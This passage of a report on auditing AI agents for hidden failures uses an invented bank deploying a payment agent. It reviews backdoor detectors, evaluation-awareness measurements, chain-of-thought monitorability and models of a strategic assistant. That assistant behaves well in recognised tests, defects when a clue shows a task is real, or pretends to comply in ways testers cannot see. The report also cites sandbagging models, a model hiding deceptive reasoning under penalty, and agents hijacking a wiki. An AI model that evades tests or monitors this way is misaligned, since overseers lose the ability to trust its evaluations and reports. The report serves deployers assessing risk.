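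Detection rates can be just as unreliable. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did well on standard benchmarks but much worse on backdoors trained more heavily or more lightly than the benchmark's default, which a real attacker has no reason to use.

A scanner may also produce a lead that an auditor cannot confirm. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a method applied to a rebuilt sleeper agent found phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. A bank with such a result would have reason to question the supplier but could not demonstrate a fault.

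Probes can detect bad behaviour very well once the trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. A probe like this could help to stop a payment in progress, but it would not reveal the backdoor in an acceptance test that never included the trigger.

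### Whether models recognise a test

The detection rates above come from models that researchers had trained to hide something specific. A model that can tell for itself when it is being tested might behave well in every test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Each model was asked whether the record it saw came from a test or from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

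A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues summarise, reported an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model works as an agent. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues found that the scores depended on the choice of questions and on which model had written the records of real use.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it notices unprompted, and they did not test whether models act on that knowledge. The limit also depends on the models having answered honestly.

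Other studies count how often a model says, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do so in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. The tests differed, so these numbers do not show a trend. Counts of written remarks are also likely to understate how often models suspect a test. In the system card that reports Mythos 5's test results, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

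Measurements of a model's internal activity can detect some awareness of being tested that the model does not write down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that this method found such awareness in about 29 per cent of audit scenarios. The notes suggest that behaviour in the other 71 per cent is a more reliable guide, which is reasonable only if the method detects most of the awareness.

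To measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed that awareness inside the model and repeated the tests. In the Opus 4.6 results quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse, and most other results changed little. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than the tests suggested, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. Mythos Preview showed a similar pattern, but it still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ordinarily did.

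On this evidence, evaluation awareness made the results look somewhat better than they should have, but it did not hide a drastically different model. The test is imperfect because, as thezvi notes, the suppression had much less effect on awareness that the model did not put into words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card for a later model, argues that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

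### Reading a model's reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, sometimes lets testers detect what its behaviour alone would not reveal. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face in July.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming a less reliable source of evidence. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misconduct from the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the finding comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. The decline means that a monitor may miss more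 misconduct, although Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests overall.

OpenAI calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of its research, but Forkast reports that two OpenAI researchers have publicly expressed deep concern about the decline. Forkast also reports that monitors that see only a model's actions work better on Astra than on its predecessor. That matters to a bank because it can record every payment instruction even if the supplier never shows it the model's reasoning.

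*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several proposed causes: pressure from monitors during training, accidentally grading the model on its reasoning, and reasoning inside the model that doesn't appear as text. Kovařík and colleagues cite an example of pressure from monitors, in which OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning. The model eventually stopped showing it but continued the original misbehaviour.

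Fortune's experts were also worried by reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of the model repeatedly, so it can do more work without writing anything down. Several worried more that other companies would follow Astra's example than about Astra itself. Outsiders will find the effect of looping hard to check. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) identifies only one family of open models that reasons well and lets researchers vary the amount of looping.

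### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

All these detection rates come from failures that researchers planted, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden behaviour in their models may be too easy to find. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues say that full performance may be easier to restore in a password-locked model than in one that underperforms in pursuit of a goal.

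Planting a failure deliberately can also make it harder to find. Taylor's red team trained its sandbagging models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it, and their chains of thought contained no plan for the blue team to find. A model that developed the same habit by accident might underperform more clumsily, and one that planned to underperform might write the plan down. But Taylor and colleagues note that a model capable of planning might also adapt to resist the testers.

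Sheshadri and colleagues respond by planting the behaviour in several ways and reporting the results for each separately. This shows how much the method matters, but nobody knows which method produces something closest to a natural failure. The objection is weakest for backdoors, because real attackers plant them too. The main uncertainty there is whether an attacker would be more skilful than the researchers. The objection is strongest for strategic misbehaviour, because researchers have no accepted natural case to compare the planted ones with.

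The invented bank reaches its agent through the supplier's interface and has no particular suspicion to investigate. It could reasonably start with a detection rate of about 35 per cent for a general audit, then check whether its decision would change at 20 per cent. Starting with the 58 per cent result would be too generous, because many commercial interfaces do not accept the raw text that the best tool needs. If the supplier scans the model's files, the bank could assume a rate near 88 per cent, but only for simple backdoors with fixed outputs. No experiment supports a figure for strategic misbehaviour, and the bank should consider that the rate may be close to zero.

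| Study | Access | Detection rate | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* | Researchers knew the triggers | Not measured | Shows that backdoors can survive safety training, not how often they occur |
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams with auditing tools | 3 of 4 teams | One model, and no decoys to measure false alarms |
| Souly and colleagues | Researchers controlled the training data | Not measured | 250 documents planted a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
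| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Model files, no training | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | Flagged all 3 sound models; one blue team |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Model files, with training | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | Flagged 2 of 3 sound models; the team ran out of time |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts | Ten guesses per attempt, and no sound models |
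| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Raw text prompts as well as chat | 58.0% of attempts | Little gain on the models that were hardest to audit |
| Microsoft | Model files | 36 of 41 poisoned models | Fixed outputs only; no false alarms among 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Model files | Every backdoor in the study | Small models; 2 of 6 clean ones flagged before a correction, none after |

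## How much a clean test result should change the decision

A clean result is the best evidence against failures that occur at random. Suppose the invented bank gives its payment agent n staged invoices with altered account details. The agent has the same chance r of wrongly releasing each payment, and a mistake on one invoice makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of a clean result is then (1 − r)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set that chance at 5 per cent:

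(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. If the agent handles 2,000 invoices correctly, the limit is 0.15 per cent. A bank that processes 40,000 changed accounts a year could still face 60 wrongly released payments a year.

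Doctors use the rule to interpret records with no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in a larger series and 12 in 100 in a smaller one.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. The limit is also an average over all invoices, so it can hide a rare circumstance in which the agent always fails. If that circumstance occurs once in 50,000 invoices, a test of 2,000 has a 4 per cent chance of including it. The bank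 would need to test about 150,000 invoices to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot establish extreme reliability by testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

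t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period t is as long as the failure-free test period t₀, the chance of no failure during t is one half. After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, there is therefore only an even chance that the next thousand will be failure-free. An even chance of a billion hours without a failure requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

Other knowledge can make up for some of the missing test evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it would have to be very strong. In one of their examples, an observer can test a program for a thousand hours and wants an even chance that it will run for a million without failing. The observer must essentially have believed it had that chance before testing began. A supplier's good record helps less than a buyer might expect. If all n of its earlier products met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that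 the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90 per cent after eight successes.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

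Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. They doubt that many real systems qualify, partly because somebody must also check whether each answer is right.

A payment agent is closer to this exception than a flight-control computer is. To bring the rule-of-three limit down to one wrong release in a million, the bank needs three million clean trials. If each takes 10 seconds, 100 copies of the agent can finish in three and a half days. Writing three million realistic invoices and knowing the correct response to each is harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make the same point about software in general in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their review of the debate 20 years later. Cheap computing has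 made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the method of judging the answers. They also reject the common belief that their first paper set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can feasibly collect.

Updates make the bank's position worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers can regain full confidence only after the repaired program has run for a long time without failure. If the supplier changes the model every month, the bank may never complete such a run.

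### Updating the chance of a hidden failure

The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often a system fails, but the bank's decision depends on p, the chance that the agent has a serious hidden failure at all. If the bank replaced p with that limit, it would be using a worst case where it needs an estimate.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how misleading it can be to treat the upper limit from the rule of three as an estimate. Suppose 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the risk, which is 12 times the old agent's known risk of 0.15 per cent. If doctors had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and were 95 per cent sure before the trial that its risk was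 below 0.75 per cent, they should now estimate the next patient's risk at 0.022 per cent. A hospital that used 1.8 per cent as its estimate might reject a drug that is probably safer than the one it already uses.

To revise its own estimate, the bank needs Bayes' rule, which combines an initial probability with new evidence. Let d be the detection rate of an audit, and assume for now that the audit never flags a sound agent. A faulty agent then passes with probability 1 − d, and a sound one always passes. After a clean result, the chance that the agent is faulty is

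p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 agents like the bank's, or 200, are faulty. An audit with a 60 per cent detection rate exposes 120 of them. The other 80 pass, as do the 9,800 sound agents, so 80 of the 9,880 agents with clean results, or 0.81 per cent, are faulty. This is below the break-even probability of 1.25 per cent, so full deployment is now better than refusal.

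If the detection rate is only 20 per cent, the audit exposes 40 faulty agents and 160 pass. The chance that an agent with a clean result is faulty is 160/9,960, or 1.61 per cent. The clean result has lowered the chance of a fault, but full deployment would still lose money on average. Measurements on planted failures suggest 35 per cent as a starting point for the detection rate of a general audit. At that rate, the chance is 1.31 per cent, which is still slightly too high for full deployment.

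### What an audit is worth

The bank can also work out the value of an audit before paying for it. Suppose it will deploy the agent fully if the result is clean and refuse it otherwise. The chance of a clean result is 1 − 0.02d, and in that case the bank collects its £5m benefit. The chance that a faulty agent passes is 0.02(1 − d), and this costs £400m. In millions of pounds, the expected result is

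5(1 − 0.02d) − 400 × 0.02(1 − d) = −3 + 7.9d

Without an audit, the bank would refuse the agent and gain nothing. The audit improves on that only if 7.9d is more than 3, so d must exceed about 38 per cent. Below that level the audit is worth nothing, because the bank should refuse the agent whatever the audit finds. If d is 60 per cent, the expected gain is £1.74m, which is the most the bank should pay for the audit.

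The audit's value depends as much on the bank's initial estimate as on the quality of the audit. The table uses the same invented figures for benefit and loss. Each cell gives the chance of a hidden failure after a clean result, followed by the most the audit is worth.

| Initial estimate of p | Detection rate 20% | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80%; £0.79m | 0.40%; £2.37m | 0.10%; £3.56m |
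| 2% | 1.61%; £0 | 0.81%; £1.74m | 0.20%; £4.11m |
| 5% | 4.04%; £0 | 2.06%; £0 | 0.52%; £2.78m |

If the bank thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent is bad, it would deploy the agent without an audit, so even a weak audit has some value because it can stop the bank from deploying a bad one. If the bank puts the chance at 5 per cent, a clean result cannot justify full deployment even when the audit detects 60 per cent of bad agents. The more worried bank therefore needs a better audit before a clean result should persuade it to deploy fully.

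These figures compare full deployment only with refusal. Limited deployment would gain the bank £2m on average even without an audit. If the bank ran an audit and allowed limited deployment only after a clean result, the expected gain would be £(2 + 0.94d)m, where d is the detection rate. Full deployment after a clean result is better only if the detection rate is above about 72 per cent. At 60 per cent, the bank should keep the limits on even after a clean result, and the audit is worth at most about £0.56m instead of £1.74m.

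A second audit could help if it catches failures that the first one misses. Two audits that each detect 60 per cent of failures would together detect 84 per cent if they missed failures independently, but that is unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini describe how, when separate teams write programs to do the same job, the programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everybody. Similarly, a failure that one auditor misses is probably harder than average for the next to find, and repeating the same audit may add almost nothing.

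### False alarms

If an audit also flags a share f of sound agents, the bank loses the £5m benefit each time it refuses one of them. The expected result, in £m, falls to −3 + 7.9d − 4.9f. With a 60 per cent detection rate and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, that is £1.25m. At the same detection rate, the audit is worth nothing if the false-alarm rate reaches about 36 per cent.

False alarms also weaken a clean result, because fewer sound agents pass. The update depends on the ratio of the rate at which faulty agents pass to the rate at which sound ones do, (1 − d)/(1 − f). If d and f are equal, a clean result is no evidence. If f is larger than d, a clean result should make the bank more suspicious. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had an f larger than d in its first verdicts, when it flagged all three sound models but only one of the two sandbaggers.

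A positive result needs the same care. Winkler and colleagues discuss the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. The programme had previously produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder, and the test detects it 99.9 per cent of the time. If the test's false-alarm rate were zero, Casey would certainly have been ill. The rule-of-three limit on that rate, 3/13,000, is supposed to be cautious, but it understated the danger. It gives a 1.8 per cent chance that she was ill, while the researchers' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3 per cent.

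A bank would have a similar problem with the backdoor scanner that raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Suppose the scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoored models, and it flags an agent that the bank initially gave a 2 per cent chance of having a backdoor. If the scanner wrongly flags one clean model in five, a rate barely consistent with the 13 results, the chance that the agent has a backdoor is now about 8 per cent. If it wrongly flags one in 15, the chance is 21 per cent. Both figures are far enough above 1.25 per cent that the bank should investigate further before deploying the agent fully, even though the alarm is probably false.

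### When the system responds to the test

So far the detection rate has been a fixed property of the audit, but when a system misbehaves strategically, the rate also depends on how the system responds to being tested. Kovařík and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of a company testing an AI coding assistant. On each task, the assistant can comply by writing secure code or defect by writing code with a security flaw. The company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant for 10,000 tasks only if it never defects in a test. The company initially assumes a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to defect once it is in use. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

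In a naive calculation, a misaligned assistant defects at random on 1 per cent of tasks, both in tests and in use. Its chance of passing 1,000 test tasks is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean result would therefore reduce the chance of misalignment from 50 per cent to less than 1 in 20,000, which would practically settle the matter. The rule of three uses the same reasoning.

Now suppose a misaligned assistant can recognise every test and its goals concern only what happens in use. It would comply in all 1,000 tests and could then defect at any time in use. A sound assistant would also pass every test, so the chance of misalignment stays at 50 per cent however many tests the company runs. For the bank, a clean audit would leave p at 2 per cent. The tests would still show that the assistant can write secure code.

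Navaie goes further and argues that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. Under Bayes' rule, this is true only if deceptive systems pass more often than sound ones. Suppose sound payment agents pass a demanding test 90 per cent of the time because they make honest mistakes, while deceptive ones are careful and always pass. A clean result would then raise the chance that the bank's agent is deceptive from 2 to 2.2 per cent, a small increase where the bank would expect a decrease.

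### When the system cannot recognise a test

Testing works better if the assistant cannot tell tests from use. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, because the deployed assistant cannot remember whether it has already passed its tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that current testing of AI agents depends on the assumption of imperfect recall.

In Kovařík and colleagues' model, such an assistant has to use the same probability of defecting, q, on every task. It receives a payoff of 1 for each defection in use, u for each time it complies in use, and nothing if the company does not deploy it. With N tests and M uses, its expected payoff is the chance of passing multiplied by what it gains afterwards:

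(1 − q)^N × [q + (1 − q)u] × M

To find the best q for the assistant, write c for 1 − q. The payoff is then proportional to c^N − (1 − u)c^(N+1). This reaches its maximum when N = (N + 1)(1 − u)c, so

q = 1 − N / [(N + 1)(1 − u)]

If complying is worth nothing to the assistant, u is zero and q is 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and if it passes, it defects about 10 times in 10,000 uses. The tests' detection rate is therefore 63 per cent. They also limit how often the assistants that pass defect, since one that defected more often would probably have failed.

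More tests would not raise that detection rate. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would defect a tenth as often and would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing. The extra tests would reduce defections after deployment, from 10 in 10,000 uses to about one.

However, these results depend heavily on u. The table applies the formula to small changes in it.

| Payoff from complying (u) | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Defections in 10,000 uses, if it passes |
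|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | About 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| −0.001 | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 100% | 0 |

If complying loses the assistant one-hundredth as much as a defection gains it, the assistant defects so often that the tests almost always expose it. If complying gains it one-thousandth as much as a defection, the assistant never defects, because defecting would risk 10,000 of those small gains. Nobody knows what u would be for a real payment agent, or whether a single number could describe its aims, so a bank should not treat 63 per cent as a measured detection rate.

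### Partial recognition and harm that testers cannot see

Real systems probably fall between the two extremes, since they can often but not always tell a test from real use. Kovařík and colleagues model this by giving the assistant an occasional clue that could appear only in a test or only in real use. On most tasks it sees no such clue. A misaligned assistant complies when it knows it is in a test and defects when it knows it is not. Its behavior without a clue is harder to predict.

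If clues are common in tests but rare in real use, their absence suggests that the task is real. The assistant may then defect on tasks without a clue, and because some of those tasks are tests, the company can catch it. If clues are common in real use, the assistant is better off waiting for one that shows the task is real. It then defects only when it is certain and complies in every test, so running more tests doesn't change the company's chance of catching it.

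Waiting for a clue can be the assistant's best strategy even when clues are rare. If the tests contain no clues and complying is worth nothing to the assistant, then by the same kind of calculation, waiting is best once a clue appears in more than about one in 1,000 real tasks. Running 10,000 tests would lower that threshold to about one in 10,000, because defecting without a clue would become riskier. In the invented bank, a clue might be a reply from a real customer or a confirmation from the payment network. If 1 per cent of real payments included one, an agent that waited could pass every test and still misdirect about 100 of its first 10,000 payments.

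The model also assumes that testers recognise every defection. Kovařík and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a third action, pretending, in which the assistant pursues its own aims as far as it can without any risk of detection. A misaligned assistant then never has a reason to comply, because pretending looks identical to the tester and has a higher payoff, though not as high as defecting. The invented bank's agent does something similar when it logs confirmations that never took place.

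This changes the meaning of the last row of the table. When complying was the only safe action, an assistant that gained slightly from complying behaved perfectly. If it can also pretend to comply, and gains at least one-thousandth as much from pretending as from defecting, it pretends on every task. It then passes every test but does some harm each time the company uses it.

### Which assumptions a deployer can influence

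Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about such models as results about reality. They give the example of a reader who concludes, from the case where the assistant can't recognize tests, that enough testing can reduce the harm as far as anyone likes. That conclusion fails if the assistant can cause harm that testers miss, or if it can sometimes be sure that it is in use. They call the models basic illustrations and want richer ones that include the cost of testing and draw on experiments with current systems. The simple models are useful for exposing the assumptions behind a safety case, so that a bank can check them one at a time.

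The bank cannot choose the agent's payoffs, but it can make tests and real use harder to tell apart. It can build its tests from old invoices and reproduce the replies and confirmations that real payments generate. It can also restrict real work to the kinds of invoice it has tested, since an unfamiliar kind could reveal that the work is real. In the model, the agent keeps no memory between tasks, so an agent that can store notes for later needs separate consideration.

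The bank has the most control over whether its testers can see the harm. If they compare the agent's log with the telephone company's call records, they can count an invented confirmation as a failure instead of a pass. Without this check, adding tests would produce more clean results even if the agent was inventing confirmations.

The bank can also use a different detection rate for each kind of failure. Suppose half of the initial 2 per cent is the chance of strategic misbehaviour, which the bank assumes the audit never detects, and the other half is the chance of failures that the audit detects 90 per cent of the time. A clean result lowers the total to 1.11 per cent, just below break-even, and about nine-tenths of what remains is strategic misbehaviour. Even a perfect audit of the other failures would lower the total only to 1.01 per cent. If strategic misbehaviour made up three-quarters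 of the initial estimate, the original audit's clean result would lower the total only to 1.56 per cent, and the bank should not deploy the agent fully.

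## What evidence to ask of the supplier and of independent testers

When its own tests cannot settle the matter, the invented bank can ask for evidence from people who know more about the agent. This evidence helps only if it bears on a specific claim about a specific use. Engineers set out the connection between evidence and claim in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that this form of argument comes from safety-critical industries.

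### Assembling the case

The bank starts with a claim precise enough to be proved false: "When version 7 of the agent pays invoices for business customers, without limits, the chance of a hidden failure that causes a serious loss within a year is below 1.25 per cent." The threshold is the break-even probability for full deployment.

The argument divides that risk among its sources. Suppose that, after weighing the evidence, the bank puts the remaining chance at 0.3 per cent for silent errors and test-gaming, 0.4 per cent for a backdoor and 0.5 per cent for strategic misbehaviour. The total is at most 1.2 per cent, so the claim just holds. The evidence for the 0.3 per cent might be staged invoices that staff checked against telephone records. For the backdoor, it might be a scan of the model's files and an account of where the training data came from. For strategic misbehaviour, it might be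 an outside audit. The bank also needs records showing that it is running the tested version.

A defeater is a fact that would make the argument fail even if all the evidence were accurate. For example, the scan may detect only backdoors with a fixed output, or the auditor may have tested the model alone while the bank's agent also reads email. The 0.5 per cent is the easiest figure to challenge because no experiment supports a detection rate for strategic misbehaviour. If a critic persuades the bank to raise it to 0.6 per cent, the total is 1.3 per cent and the claim fails. The bank could then make a more modest claim for limited deployment, which breaks even at 6 per cent and which the same evidence comfortably supports.

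Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use Assurance 2.0, a method for examining whether the evidence supports the claim, what objections ("defeaters") a challenger can find and how much doubt remains. They warn that a case can look consistent because its writers left out awkward facts or defined the system too narrowly. The bank's case, for example, would look stronger if it left out the email system, where the agent might mistake an old confirmation for a new one. The tools that produce the evidence, including the agent's own log, can also be attacked.

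If a piece of evidence is missing, the bank should not let good results elsewhere make up for it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a readiness score that combines an agent's tested behaviour, working context, compliance and governance. An agent that scored 95 on three of these and 20 on the fourth would have an ordinary average of 76, but the paper's formula, a geometric mean, gives 64. Even that score might hide a serious defect, so a separate rule blocks release when required evidence is absent. Bousetouane is affiliated with the firm behind the scoring tool, but a bank can adopt the blocking rule without the score.

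### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it shows about hidden failure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's test report | How the model behaved in conditions the supplier chose | Behaviour the tests did not provoke, and whether the model recognised them as tests |
| Training-data provenance | How easily an outsider could have planted a backdoor | Whether anybody did, and what habits training rewarded by accident |
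| Outside audit | Whether people other than the seller found anything | Whatever lay outside the agreed scope, and failures that current methods miss |
| Access to internals | Traces of some backdoors, and some unspoken awareness of being tested | Backdoors with varied outputs, and leads that nobody can confirm |
| Trial in the deployer's own setting | Silent errors on real work, including faults in how the agent uses the bank's other software | Triggers that did not come up, and misconduct that begins only with wider authority |
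| Operating record | Failures that occur at random and that somebody would notice | New versions, unused triggers, and failures that the agent's own log conceals |

An operating record can expose faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began limited use of a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. A bank should therefore ask a supplier how long its own staff have used the model with tools, and what went wrong.

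### What suppliers publish

The main public document about a model is usually its system card, in which the supplier describes the model, its tests and its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card states that OpenAI treats the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and has therefore added safeguards. It describes the training data only broadly, as diverse datasets that include public information from the internet, which gives a bank almost no evidence about whether the data contained 250 poisoned documents.

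Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI companies on openness, records the name of OpenAI's web crawler and how website owners can block it. This helps a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of the training data, but it doesn't help a bank find out who might have inserted something into that data.

OpenAI's published findings on GPT-6 Astra illustrate how a supplier argues that a model is acceptably aligned. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol supports the claim that Astra behaves better than the older model, but a bank needs to know how well Astra behaves in absolute terms. The comparison also relied on OpenAI's own simulation. Apollo Research provided the outside check but put limited weight on its own tests, so neither result gives the bank a number to replace its 0.5 per cent.

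Suppliers have begun to write safety cases, though mostly to support their own decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the proposed measures, including tamper-proof records of what agents do, limits on how often a model may recognise a test before work stops, and hiding a model's reasoning from the automatic graders so that the model doesn't learn to disguise its reasoning. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment.

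OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers. A bank benefits from this indirectly, but a review of whether OpenAI can safely release a model to the public does not establish that a particular bank can let it move money unsupervised.

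The same gap appears in the research literature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough, but its definition of a developer excludes firms that build products on someone else's model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses risk under Californian and European Union law, has a similar limit. It covers catastrophic and systemic risks, so it need not address a theft from a single bank's customers. Barrett and colleagues suggest that suppliers provide a component safety case for the general-purpose model, which each customer could build into a case for its own use. They report that frontier developers do not currently offer these.

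### What the bank cannot see, and what an update changes

A bank that reaches its agent through a supplier's interface usually cannot obtain the model's weights (its learned numbers), its training data or the history of how its behaviour changed in training. It needs the weights to run a scanner or a probe, and the history to look for any moment when the model began to game its rewards. The bank can get the weights by choosing a model whose files are public, but those files seldom include the training data or the history. For whatever it cannot obtain, the bank must rely on somebody who has seen it, and establish what that person saw.

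The buyer must also find out whether the evidence still applies. The supplier may replace the model without renaming the product. OpenAI points out in its guidance on outside evaluations that an agent's performance also depends on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and helps it recover from mistakes. A change to the harness can therefore undermine an audit even when the model stays the same. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state what claim the test setup was meant to support, which helps a buyer judge whether an old result applies to a changed system.

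The risk from small updates adds up. Suppose an audit has lowered the invented bank's estimate of the chance of a hidden failure from 2 to 0.81 per cent, and each monthly update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a new one. If no update removes an old failure, the estimate passes the 1.25 per cent break-even point after the fifth update. After 12 updates it is 1.99 per cent, nearly the same as before the audit.

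### Terms to put in the contract

The bank can protect its evidence by negotiating terms before it signs, while it can still walk away. The term that does the most to keep an audit valid is version pinning, which requires the supplier to keep serving the same model and harness until the bank agrees to a change. Pinning also preserves any fault in that version, including one the supplier has since fixed for other customers. The contract should therefore allow urgent fixes, with tighter limits on the agent until the bank has retested it.

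For ordinary changes, the supplier should give the bank enough notice to repeat its tests, and should describe what it has altered more specifically than "improved performance". If the supplier has retrained the model on new data, the bank has to reconsider its evidence on backdoors, whereas adding a telephone tool mainly affects the tests of the confirmation rule.

Audit rights should let a tester chosen by the bank examine the version of the model the bank uses. Suppliers have good reasons to protect trade secrets and other customers' data, so the tester might inspect the model on the supplier's premises and give the bank only the conclusions. The contract then needs to let the tester list every request the supplier refused.

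What a supplier must report depends on how the contract defines an incident. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident. A contract that required notice only of security breaches would not have obliged OpenAI to tell the customer. In September the company adopted a broader rule for its own disclosures. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the rule covers unauthorised actions and attempts to evade oversight, whether or not they cause harm or are part of a pattern. That is a good starting definition for a bank, provided the contract also sets a reporting deadline, because the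 earliest of the six cases OpenAI published that month dated from the previous October.

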